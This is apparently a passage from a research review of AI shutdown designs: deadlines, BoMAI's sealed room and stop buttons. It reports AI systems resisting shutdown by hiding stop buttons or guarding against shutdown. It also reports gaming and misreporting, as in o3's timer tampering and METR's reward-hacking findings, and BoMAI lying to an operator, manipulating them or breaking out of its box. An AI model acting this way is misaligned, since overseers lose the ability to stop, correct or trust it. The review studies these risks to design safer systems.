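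Dalrymple replied that his proof assumes a policy that shuts down with probability 1, which he thought was nearly true of something like a laundry robot. His critics answered with Cromwell's rule, the principle that no one should assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a matter of fact. Cosmic rays can flip a bit in any computer. Dalrymple granted the point for an agent that understands its own hardware. If a shutdown fails with some small probability ε, he suggested, designers should not choose C so large that 1 − 1/C exceeds 1 − ε. He guessed that the remaining incentive would then be too weak to make building a successor worthwhile.

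His proof extends to this case with a little arithmetic that neither he nor his critics supplied. Suppose the most reliable policy available fails to shut down with probability ε. Its expected total is no longer at least τ₁ × L but at least

τ₁ × L − ε × C × τ₁ × (H − L)

The optimal agent must do at least this well. Comparing this with the earlier upper limit on its total gives

p ≥ 1 − 1/C − ε

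So the guarantee weakens only slightly. For C = 20 and ε = 1%, it falls from 95% to 94%.

The incentive is a bigger concern. A failure costs C times the maximum task reward and happens with probability ε, so removing it is worth ε × C of that maximum. For the robot this is 1% × 20 = 20%, or two shirts out of ten. The same calculation for other values of C, with ε still at 1%, gives:

| C | Penalty | Guaranteed probability of shutdown | Value of removing the 1% failure |
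|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 79% | half a shirt |
| 20 | 200 | 94% | 2 shirts |
| 100 | 1,000 | 98% | 10 shirts |

Dalrymple's condition allows any C up to 1/ε, which is 100 here. When C is 100, removing the failure is worth as much as the whole basket of laundry. The condition keeps the incentive from exceeding the value of the task, but doesn't guarantee that it is small.

Whether the robot acts on the incentive depends on how long a guard takes to set up. With C = 20, folding nine shirts and then switching off has an expected score of 9 − 2 = 7. If a perfectly reliable guard takes one minute to set up, the robot folds eight shirts and expects 8, so it does better with the guard. If the guard takes three minutes, the robot expects 6 and does better without it. Dalrymple's guess may well be right for a robot with only ten minutes, since a dependable guard is hard to build in under two.

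It looks weaker for an agent with time to spare. One critic argued that an agent that is highly confident it has finished its task, with half a day left, will pursue whatever small gains in expected utility remain. If the basket holds only five shirts, the robot finishes at minute five and can spend four minutes on a guard without finishing fewer shirts. Any positive value from the guard is then enough reason to arrange one. If a designer has stretched the penalty phase to sixty steps, a shutdown that fails permanently loses the robot 12,000 points, so avoiding a 1% chance of it is worth 120 shirts. The longer phase does more to stop a late robot, but it also gives a punctual one much more reason to arrange for a guard.

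### Settling for enough, or for less effort

Dalrymple and one of his critics both thought that satisficing might help. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold instead of looking for the highest score. If the threshold is 6.5, folding nine shirts and switching off is good enough because its expected score is 7, so the robot doesn't need a guard. The critic also wondered whether a satisficer with a shutdown timer would avoid rewriting itself as an unlimited maximizer, since a maximizer would be harder to shut down reliably.

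A satisficer doesn't need a guard, but it might still use one. The plan with the guard scores 8, which also clears the threshold, and the robot might find that plan first. Dalrymple suggested a second criterion to deal with leftover time, in which the agent uses as little energy as possible once it has reached the maximum. Taken literally, this wouldn't help a robot with a 1% chance of failure. A guard, or a guard for the guard, could always raise its score a little, so the robot would never reach the maximum and the energy criterion would never apply.

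The two ideas work better together. Suppose the robot considers every plan that scores at least 6.5 and chooses the one that takes the least energy. Folding eight shirts and switching off scores only 6, so it folds nine and switches off, which is what its owner wanted. But this depends on the designer knowing ε. If shutdown actually fails 2% of the time, the same plan scores 9 − 4 = 5, which is below the threshold, and the robot has to look for something more reliable, such as a guard.

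Subtracting a penalty for energy use from the reward is simpler but less dependable. The penalty has to be below one point for folding a shirt, or the robot won't fold at all, and above two points for a guard, to deter the robot from using one. This is possible only if a guard takes more than twice the energy of folding a shirt, but a guard could be a short program on a nearby computer, which takes far less. The energy that computer uses afterwards may not count against the robot at all.

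### Time limits and timers in practice

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the best-known case of a program trying to change its own time limit. The system, associated with the company Sakana AI, uses language models to run experiments and write research papers. When its experiments ran past the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It ran with very little sandboxing (barriers between its code and the rest of the computer).

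People who looked at the details were less impressed than the commentators who described this as an AI gone rogue. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes one of them, Jimmy Koppel, who pointed out that the coding tool works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix. If the error is that the program ran out of time, a longer limit is an obvious fix. Readers who compared the published screenshots with the released code added that the limit seemed to be in the experiment file, which the system was told to edit. They found no instruction to leave the limit alone. The released version enforces the limit from a separate program.

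On that reading, the case gives little evidence about whether the system was trying to get more time for itself. It mainly shows that a deadline, like a step counter, is vulnerable when it is stored in a file the agent can edit.

Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for some later cases. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, describes tests in which models had to write fast programs. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 interfered with how the test measured execution time, so that its program seemed to finish almost instantly. When asked whether this plan matched the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR counted cheating in 6 of 24 runs of one such task, and its examples include tampering with the timer. In another task, the model cheated in all 21 runs, for instance by making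 a script appear much faster than it was. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference in that task.

These models were trying to look fast, and none of them gained extra working time. But the robot that resets the scorer's clock does something similar, since in both cases the score depends on a measured time that the agent can interfere with. METR found a trace of the same behaviour in the human testers who did the tasks for comparison. They had to start their own clocks, and on rare occasions didn't do so on time.

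*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a public investigation of agents that used an outside "heartbeat" signal to probe when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from internal runs at OpenAI. An agent can find out when its run ends without changing it, and a shutdown timer needs an agent that knows the time. But the same knowledge would help an agent that meant to interfere.

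An agent that isn't given a clock may still be able to get the time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady beat. Bird and Layzell chose to leave out capacitors, the parts that usually set the rhythm. The search found a circuit that scored nearly perfectly, but the circuit was a radio receiver picking up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These signals looked steady enough because the test sampled the output for only two milliseconds at a time. The search could do this without any notion of time or cheating because it had access to a physical world with other regular signals in it, as any household robot does.

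### How well language models track time

A shutdown timer works only if the agent acts on a good estimate of t, and a language model has no built-in clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes wall-clock time from a model's own time, which advances only as it produces tokens. A model that knew its own speed could in principle work out the elapsed time from the number of tokens while it was writing, but it produces no tokens while it waits for the next message. *Timely Machine* (2026) adds that even during a task, the token count no longer indicates the elapsed time once the model calls tools, because the elapsed time then includes the time each tool takes.

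Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested four models on 68 short tasks. When asked beforehand how long they would take, GPT-5 typically gave answers about six times too long, and GPT-4o about four times. They often predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds, as if a person were doing the work. The other two models, both small and open, gave estimates with no significant relation to the real times. GPT-4o also misjudged times afterwards. It estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and in longer tasks with tools it estimated 30 seconds for runs of ten minutes. Underestimating is the dangerous error for a shutdown timer, because an agent that thinks 30 seconds have passed has no reason to stop.

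Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found much better results with newer models. They gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents ran in their makers' own software and had access to a clock. A separate timer that the agents could not reach recorded how long each run took.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Change in run time when asked for 16 times longer |
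|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times longer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times longer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times longer |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the request. In one run it had 75 seconds to answer a hard question, but it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after fifteen. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable and Astra in each other's software, most of the gap between the two remained, so the gap comes mainly from the models.

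None of this directly tests a deadline. The agents were told to work for the full period, so finishing slightly late is a natural result, and about a third of Astra's runs did finish late, mostly by a little. With a shutdown timer, an overrun of a few seconds is a complete failure, so an agent would have reason to aim early. The runs do give some evidence about what agents do with spare time. In 74 of 158 Astra runs with readable records, the agent went back over earlier work, and in 14 it explicitly slept after it seemed to have finished. The first group is consistent with the critic's expectation that agents would use leftover time for small gains, though these agents had been told to keep working.

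To plan an action before a deadline, an agent has to predict how long the action will take, and agents still do this poorly. Astra's predictions of task length were typically off by a factor of 2.9, even though it could keep to a requested time. All three agents usually overestimated. An agent that overestimates will skip work it had time to do, particularly if the penalty for being late is twenty times the value of the task.

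The agents' estimates of time already spent depended on timestamps and similar clues in their records. With these clues, Sol's estimates of how long a finished run had taken were typically off by only 7%. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the clues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Astra's and Fable's rose to a factor of about 2.6. An error of 2.6 times would mean estimating a ten-minute run at about four minutes or 26 minutes. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short question-and-answer runs.

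Such an agent therefore estimates the time from a set of readings, and anything that alters the timestamps in its record could alter that estimate. Even correct readings may not be enough. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether models take account of elapsed time when they decide whether to use a tool again. Stating how much time had passed since the last message made no difference for most models and improved the rest by at most 4%.

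## Ending when an operator opens the door

A clock deadline depends on someone reading the time correctly. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), the closed-room agent mentioned earlier, relies mainly on a door opening to end an episode. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the room and the agent's reward and initial beliefs, making it the fullest attempt to give an episode a physical end.

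### The room and the button

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each of an episode's m steps, it displays a short text on a screen, and the operator enters a text reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside, and no information can leave while the door is closed.

The operator can leave early by pressing a button. Before the door opens, the computer completes the episode by giving BoMAI a reward of 0 and an empty observation for each remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator enters and begins it, which locks the door again. Cohen and colleagues add a time limit so that no episode can last forever.

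The design therefore combines a step count, an operator's signal and a clock. Formally, every episode has m steps, and pressing the button only fills the remaining steps with zeros. The clock matters least, because if it ran slow, BoMAI would get more time in a sealed room, which would bring it no closer to power outside.

### Why the order of events matters

Power outside the room is useless to BoMAI only because its rewards are final before the door opens. If a laundry robot worked in such a room and its owner could still add points after leaving, it would be in the same position as the robot whose supervisor counted the pile late. It could gain points by persuading the owner to fetch a neighbour who folds more shirts, or by getting control of the scoring program. If the owner has to finalize the score before the door unlocks, neither would earn the robot any points, even if the neighbour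 still came and folded shirts.

A designer can enforce this order without measuring time accurately. The door needs a lock that can't release until the computer has recorded the zeros, much as a washing machine stays locked until the drum has stopped. The drawback is that the agent can't affect the outside world during an episode. BoMAI could propose an experiment for a researcher to run later, but it couldn't repair a live website, because the repair has to happen while the agent is still earning reward.

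### A reason to keep the operator inside

Ending early gives BoMAI no reward for the remaining steps, so E = 0 in the earlier comparison. Its rewards are never negative, so V can't be below zero. BoMAI therefore never gains by ending the episode sooner, and it gains by delaying the end whenever it expects any further reward.

Wei Dai gave an example in the comments on Cohen's online post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). The operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI does better to say no, because an operator who hears "yes" will leave. Suppose 80 steps remain, including this one. An honest answer earns at most 1 point for this step and 0 for each of the other 79. A false answer that keeps the operator in the room earns more if the average reward over the 80 steps is above 1/80. Such a lie could kill the operator,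 even though it gives BoMAI no power outside the room and the step count and time limit cap how long BoMAI can keep the operator there.

Dai suggested replacing the separate rewards with one total reward for the episode, which the operator could enter at any time. Cohen agreed that this could work and said that entering the reward could end the episode. BoMAI would then gain nothing from extra steps in themselves, but it would still have some incentive to delay. If an operator rushed out without entering a reward, BoMAI would get zero, so it would still prefer to hide an emergency. BoMAI could also gain by prolonging a conversation if it expected to persuade the operator to give a higher reward. If the operator would give 0.6 now and 0.9 after another hour of persuasion, then E = 0.6 and V = 0.9.

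The 2021 version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, keeps the separate rewards and the zeros for an early exit, so the original incentive remains.

### Rewards "set in silicon"

Cohen and colleagues raise a difficulty with their own argument. They first say the rewards are set in stone when the door opens, then correct this to "set in silicon", because a computer stores them in its memory. The 2021 version calls silicon "a famously mutable substrate". An advanced agent might wonder whether it could trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving, that changes the memory cell holding its reward.

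Whether this tempts BoMAI depends on what it takes its reward to be. BoMAI learns a model of the world from experience, and at least two models fit that experience equally well:

- The reward is the number that the operator enters.
- The reward is the number that the computer ends up storing, including any later change.

The two make the same predictions as long as nobody has altered the memory, so BoMAI can't tell from ordinary experience which is right. Outside power is useless to BoMAI if it believes the first, but could be worth up to m points if it believes the second. The shutdown timer had a similar ambiguity between real elapsed time and the reading on the scorer's clock.

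Cohen and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which BoMAI's actions can't affect the current rewards through the outside world. But they warn that such a diagram doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent acts on its own model, which may have a different structure.

### Favouring models that need less memory

The proposed solution is to start the second kind of model at a disadvantage. BoMAI's prior gives every possible model a weight before any evidence comes in. BoMAI adjusts these weights as it learns, and at the start of each episode it picks the model with the highest weight and plans with that one alone.

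Each model is a program that reads BoMAI's actions and outputs observations and rewards. It alternates between two phases. During an episode it can produce output but can use only ℓ cells of memory. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but can't produce any output. Its prior weight is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

During the episode, a program for the first model needs memory only to keep track of the room. It can treat the outside world as frozen, then work out what happened there between episodes, when its memory isn't limited. A program for the second model has to output a reward that depends on what the operator does after leaving. Since it can output rewards only during the episode, it has to predict those later events with limited memory, which should take more memory cells.

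If β is 1/2, each extra cell halves a model's weight, so a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts out about a million times less likely. That ratio stays the same whatever the evidence, as long as the two models make the same predictions.

The 2021 version also counts a program's internal states, because a program can store information in them. Doubling the number of states counts as one more memory cell.

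Cohen and colleagues assume that the second kind of model needs more memory, and they call this the Space Requirements Assumption. They call a model benign if the reward it predicts matches some real quantity that doesn't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. The number the operator enters is such a quantity, but a stored number that someone may alter next week is not. The full assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does.

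This is plausible but not certain. A program might save memory by describing the room slightly less exactly, and use that memory to roughly model the world outside. The assumption only has to hold for models above some very high level of accuracy, which leaves less room for this trade but doesn't rule it out.

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard. For each task, they found the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median, measuring size by the network's widest internal layer. That layer had 8 units in a task with 3 variables and 1,600 in one with 24, though another task with 24 variables needed only 400. Larger environments tended to need larger networks. But these networks were built to perform well at control tasks, which is very different from modelling a room with or without the world around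 it. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter.

### What the theorem guarantees

With this assumption they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem. Let P(β) be the probability that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model. Then

P(β) approaches 1 as β approaches 0

In the proof, BoMAI's predictions about the results of its own behaviour eventually become arbitrarily accurate. With a small enough β, it will probably stop choosing models that use more memory than a perfectly accurate one. By assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would have to use more memory than that. So BoMAI eventually chooses only benign models.

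If the true model starts with more than c times the combined weight of all the models that need more memory, the probability that those models keep returning to the top forever is below 1/c. If c is 1,000, the probability is below 0.1%.

The theorem doesn't establish how many episodes this takes, or what BoMAI may do before then. It also requires the true environment to be among the models BoMAI considers. BoMAI would therefore have to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives, so it is only a theoretical design. Cohen and colleagues also assume, as they say all results in computer science do, that nobody has tampered with the computer. That assumption is awkward here because the theorem would no longer apply if BoMAI arranged some tampering in an early episode, while it was still using a bad model.

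A stricter memory penalty, meaning a smaller β, makes eventual good behaviour more certain, but it can also slow BoMAI's learning and so may postpone that behaviour. The true model needs memory too, so a smaller β lowers its starting odds against simpler, false models. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 cells and a crude false one needs 100. If β is 1/2, the evidence has to double the odds in favour of the true model 900 times before BoMAI prefers it. If β is 1/10, it has to double them about 3,000 times.

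### Behaviour before the limit

One of Hobson's main objections in *How BoMAI Might fail* concerns the early episodes. He imagines that BoMAI tries to take over the world after an episode, and a magic angel stops the plan the moment the episode ends. BoMAI tries again, but eventually learns that such plans never work, so the angel has to intervene only a finite number of times. In reality there is no angel, and an early attempt could succeed. Hobson adds that BoMAI would be slowest to give up plans that sacrifice little reward within the episode.

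The story doesn't quite match how BoMAI works, because the memory penalty counts against such plans from the first episode. BoMAI doesn't need to try one and fail before rejecting it. But the theorem allows a finite number of bad episodes, and one could be enough to cause harm.

A reader of Cohen's post made a related argument about an earlier version of the proof, which was that a false model can mislead BoMAI only when its predictions differ from the true model's. Each time BoMAI acts on such a prediction, it tests the prediction, and the false model loses weight. BoMAI can therefore make only finitely many such mistakes. If that is right, good behaviour in the limit follows from trial and error, without any special prior. Cohen replied that he had wanted a result that didn't depend on dangerous behaviour along the way. If so, the prior is most valuable in the early episodes, which the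 theorem doesn't cover.

For those episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens early. A human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes while BoMAI is still learning, could teach it this deliberately. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn this simple fact long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. Cohen and colleagues accept that some readers will find this argument "hand-waving".

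The proposed order of learning is reasonable, and it is a good answer to crude plans that involve getting the door open, but a weaker one to the plan to alter the memory. BoMAI can learn from early exits that the remaining steps give no reward, but not whether someone could later change the rewards already stored.

Cohen also suggested letting the mentor choose every action for a long initial period. This helps but can't cover the whole gap, because BoMAI's predictions about its own choices are tested only once it starts making them. He thought BoMAI would have to be confused to be dangerous in that period, and said he couldn't think of a plausible model that would make it so.

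### What leaves with the operator

Hobson's other main objection would apply even if BoMAI were benign from its first episode. BoMAI acts to maximize its score, and the easiest way to do that may be to win over the operator. Suppose it finds a very convincing argument that people should do whatever AI systems want. The argument gets BoMAI a high score inside the room, and then the operator leaves and repeats it to other people. BoMAI never aimed to spread the argument, but it had no reason to prevent this.

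Dai had raised much the same worry with Cohen. He thought BoMAI might teach the operator a world view that implied being generous to it, or give answers so striking that the operator would want to spread them. He put the chance that something like this was BoMAI's best strategy above 90% if the conversations and answers were long enough, and he suggested limiting the length of both. The step count would then provide some safety by limiting how long BoMAI had to persuade anyone.

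Cohen agreed that BoMAI might make the operator devoted to it. But he argued that very surprising outcomes, such as extinction, usually need something working to bring them about. Most people with an unusual motive can't take over the world, and BoMAI has no reason to help the operator learn how. He thought it was reasonable to ask whether an AI could produce dangerous new states of mind, just as it was reasonable to ask whether the unprecedented heat of the first nuclear reaction would ignite the atmosphere. Dai feared something less extreme than extinction, a bad but extremely persuasive idea that would permanently limit what humanity could achieve.

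Cohen's argument is stronger against harms that need skill and planning than against ideas that spread by themselves. BoMAI would choose its words to persuade one person, and the same words may well persuade others.

As a safeguard, Cohen proposed dividing the room in half. A second operator would watch the first for signs of hypnosis or attempts to communicate with the second, and could do nothing except end the episode. If the first design failed, the designers could change it and try again. Dai replied that repeated attempts would raise the chance of hitting a catastrophic form of manipulation. If each attempt carried a 1% chance, ten attempts would carry nearly 10%. Cohen wasn't convinced. The second operator would also give BoMAI a new incentive to make its persuasion look like ordinary good advice, because it would get zero reward for the rest of the episode if the second operator noticed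 anything.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high score, and it wouldn't care enough about the outside to call off the threat. Their main reply is that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This works if the operator realizes that they are BoMAI's only route to the outside, but not if they carry out its plan without knowing it.

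*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* adds two variants meant to produce answers that are correct as well as convincing. The first puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question in front of the operator. In an ordinary debate, each agent has reason to seek outside power to settle the result in its favour. In the room, both agents lose if the door opens early. If an early exit counted as a draw, a debater who was going to lose would gain by driving the operator out, but because it counts as a loss, the debater gains nothing.

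At the end of each episode in the second variant, the operator reads about a hypothetical event and states how likely it is. BoMAI scores well if this forecast proves accurate, which may become clear only after the door has opened. This changes the order on which the original argument depends, so power over the outside world could affect the score. The 2021 version deals with this by having BoMAI predict the record of what happened as though its own actions couldn't affect that record. The variant's safety therefore depends on this built-in assumption as well as on the door.

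### Proposals for a stronger box

The argument also assumes that nothing gets out before the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues propose a room to make this true. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, from the inside out, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, a second concrete box and a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but not reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. Blocking one of these beams, the exit button, ends the episode, lets air into the vacuums and unlocks the doors.

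If the pressure in either vacuum rises at any other time, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. Cohen and colleagues say the operator's job would still be much less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. They think a nation or a large company could afford the room. They also consider whether the operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but dismiss the idea because a typical person blocks only one every few years.

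The alarm helps ensure that the episode ends before anyone gets out, because breaking out without first ending it destroys the computer that BoMAI's reward depends on.

Hobson wasn't convinced that the room would contain BoMAI. The operator can see the screen, so BoMAI may be able to talk the operator into helping it. The sensors and wiring that are supposed to end the episode are also close to the computer, and BoMAI might find a way to interfere with them. A design that ends an episode when a door opens has to protect the door's hardware, just as a design that uses a deadline has to protect the clock.

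One reader of Cohen's post didn't trust any box to hold a superintelligent AI, and thought BoMAI's safety came instead from always taking the easiest route to a high score. On this view, if BoMAI can win over the operator, it has no need to attempt anything harder, such as breaking out. But if the designers choose an operator who is hard to win over, breaking out becomes more attractive.

Suppose 80 steps remain, and BoMAI could try to break out and get outside help that would secure the full 80 points. If the attempt fails, the alarm goes off and it gets nothing. With a generous operator who gives 0.9 points a step, BoMAI expects 72 points from staying in the box, so it should try to break out only if its chance of success is above 90%. With a strict operator who gives 0.2, it expects 16, and a chance above 20% is enough. Measures that protect the operator from manipulation, such as adding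 a second operator, can therefore give BoMAI more incentive to break out.

Cohen disagreed about where the safety comes from. He said that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world if and only if the box is secure, and that the design isn't safe if the box can't contain the agent. The calculation supports him on the need for a secure box. A generous operator makes breaking out less tempting, but an agent confident enough of success would still try.

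## Ending on a stop signal the agent could influence

BoMAI's operator can end an episode with a button, but BoMAI works in a sealed room. A laundry robot doesn't, so it may be able to hide the stop button or talk its owner out of pressing it. Owners still want a stop signal because they can use it whenever they see a reason to. If the robot picks up the cat along with the towels in minute three, its owner could stop it then, while a ten-minute timer would let it carry on for another seven minutes.

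Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, treats a stop button as a safeguard for when every other assurance has failed, and works out what it is worth when designers have made a mistake. He imagines a system that learns what a person wants from the person's instructions but has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases the error causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. If the system decides for itself whether to obey an order to stop, the faulty version ignores the order. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is then negative whatever the person orders. If the system always obeys an order to stop, the person can get an average of 0.9.

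People are also a weak point. Conitzer notes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that they have to judge correctly when a system should stop and then give up whatever benefits they were getting from it.

### Why an agent would interfere

Suppose the robot has seven shirts left at minute three, and there is a 30% chance that its owner is about to stop it. If it leaves the button alone, it will finish 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 of them on average. If it spends a minute hiding the button to cut the chance to 10%, it has time for only six shirts, but its average rises to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so hiding the button is the better plan. A robot that loses points until the basket is empty, like the one that did better to unplug itself, gains by getting its owner to press the button, perhaps by throwing shirts on the floor.

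In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves more generally that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. The proof doesn't require the agent to maximize a reward, but it does require the agent to have fairly consistent preferences, think at least one step ahead, and be indifferent to interfering as such. Thornley also shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later. A limited horizon limits how much it will give up. A robot that counts only ten minutes of folding can't lose more than ten shirts to an early stop, so it will never give up more than ten shirts to avoid one.

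Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the proof leaves out the information a request to stop gives the agent. Such a request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares what people want may prefer to stop once it hears one. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked.

This is a good reply for an agent whose goals are roughly right. It doesn't help with Carey's faulty system, which receives the request and still expects to do better by continuing. Researchers have proposed several designs meant to work even when the agent's goals are wrong, and each assumes something about the moment the episode ends.

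### Paying the agent for the time it loses

Utility indifference compensates the agent for being stopped. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, describes the payment as the difference between two expected values. If R is the agent's original reward and R′ the reward that replaces it, the payment is

C = V\*(R) − V(R′)

where V\*(R) is the most the agent could have expected if R had continued, and V(R′) is what it expects now. Suppose the owner stops the robot at minute four, with four shirts folded and six to go, and being off earns nothing. The payment is 6 − 0 = 6, for a total of 10. If the owner stops it at minute eight, the payment is 2 and the total is still 10. The robot has no reason to delay the signal or to bring it on.

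Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove that such an agent acts as well as possible for R before the switch and for R′ after it. Their example is a robot that hands out "over 18" wristbands at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Without the correction, the robot gives everybody a wristband, because that earns about 0.99 points per customer, while judging ages honestly earns about 0.50. The correction cancels what the robot would gain at the bar, so it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

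The drawback is that the agent doesn't prepare for the switch either. If a robot's owner usually stops it at minute five, the robot will still start a job that needs its attention at minute eight.

In the proof, the switch happens at a fixed step, and the compensating reward follows immediately. A stop signal can come at any time, so some program has to register it and work out what the robot would have earned. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows how its world works, and say that if it doesn't, the calculation should use the agent's own estimates. This matters because a different estimate would give the robot a reason to influence the signal. If the robot expects six more shirts but the program rewards it for eight, it gains two points by getting itself stopped. If the program rewards it for four, it gains two by avoiding the signal.

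Even a perfect compensatory reward gives the robot no reason to stop promptly. If the signal comes at minute four and the robot registers it at minute six, the robot has folded two more shirts and its compensatory reward is two points smaller, so its total is the same. The signal therefore has to work without the robot's cooperation.

The arrangement is also fragile because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, their agent would lose nothing by deleting the payment. They suggest leaving a small fraction of V(R′) uncancelled, so that the agent gains by keeping the payment in place. But if being off earns the robot nothing, any fraction of that is also zero, so the designer would have to give being off some value.

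Carey found a similar weakness in a version that calculates the compensating reward only when the agent reaches a point where someone can stop it. The agent lets people stop it if avoiding that point would slightly lower its reward, but avoids the point if doing so would slightly raise it. For instance, a robot might find that it could fold slightly faster by using the battery from its stop-signal receiver. Designers could instead set the compensating reward to equal what the agent would get by avoiding shutdown, but then the agent would be indifferent and its choice would be undefined. Letting a person break every tie would mean asking them at nearly every step.

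### Comparing only runs of the same length

Thornley argues that ties between short and long runs are easily broken. Suppose an agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each. That makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent ranks every pair of outcomes, with exact ties allowed, at most six of those pairs can be ties. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers either the short run or the long one.

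His solution is to drop the assumption that the agent ranks every pair of trajectories, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Under the condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent may prefer one trajectory to another only if both have the same length. "Prefer" here means "reliably choose", so an agent with no preference between two trajectories sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

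A robot that satisfies POST prefers three shirts in three minutes to two in the same time, and ten shirts in ten minutes to nine. It has no preference between three shirts in three minutes and ten shirts in ten minutes, and it still has none if someone adds a shirt to either option. If it valued the two options equally, it would prefer whichever one gained the extra shirt.

In practice a robot can't simply pick a length, because it doesn't know when its owner will stop it. The hope is that an agent trained to satisfy POST will also be neutral, meaning it won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. A neutral agent judges each plan by how well the plan does at each length, as though the agent couldn't affect the chance of shutdown. Suppose the owner may stop the robot at minute three or let it run to minute ten, and hiding the stop button takes a minute.

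| Plan | Shirts if stopped at minute 3 | Shirts if stopped at minute 10 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 (50% chance) | 10 (50% chance) | 6.5 |
| Hide the button | 2 (10% chance) | 9 (90% chance) | 8.3 |

An ordinary maximizer chooses by the last column, so it hides the button. A neutral robot leaves the button alone, because hiding it means one fewer shirt at either episode length. For the same reason, it won't spend a minute fixing a stop button that has come loose.

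The training method is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, over many rounds. In one grid a round lasts four moves, or eight if the agent steps on a square that delays the end. A coin of value c earns

λ^(n − E/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could collect in a round of that length, so a perfect round earns the same whether it is short or long. E is the number of rounds so far, n is how many of them had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the first ten rounds were all short, the multiplier is about 0.59 for another short round and 1.69 for a long one. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect all it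 can either way.

Two scores measure the result. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the round. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent picks between lengths. With two lengths, the score is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. Thorstad reports that in the latest work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) used DReST to train neural-network agents that came close to the best possible score on both measures in grid worlds.

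A neutral agent in such a grid still delays the end half the time, which would be unacceptable in a household robot. The delay square always adds the same number of moves, so the agent is choosing the episode's length directly. The case for safety depends on how the agent behaves when it is uncertain about the length and must give something up to interfere with the stop signal. A high neutrality score in the grid is therefore good evidence that the agent chooses lengths at random, but only indirect evidence that it would refuse to give something up for a longer run. If the agent gives up nothing by interfering, neutrality doesn't rule out interference.

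Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose a short round offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent takes the long round and gets 100, while a neutral agent averages 50.5, and the gap grows with the number of coins in the long round. He thinks agents often should prefer to keep going, because they can do more good that way. This objection matters when an agent could usefully take longer and nobody minds. It is weaker if people want to decide the length themselves, because then they want an agent that won't extend its own run.

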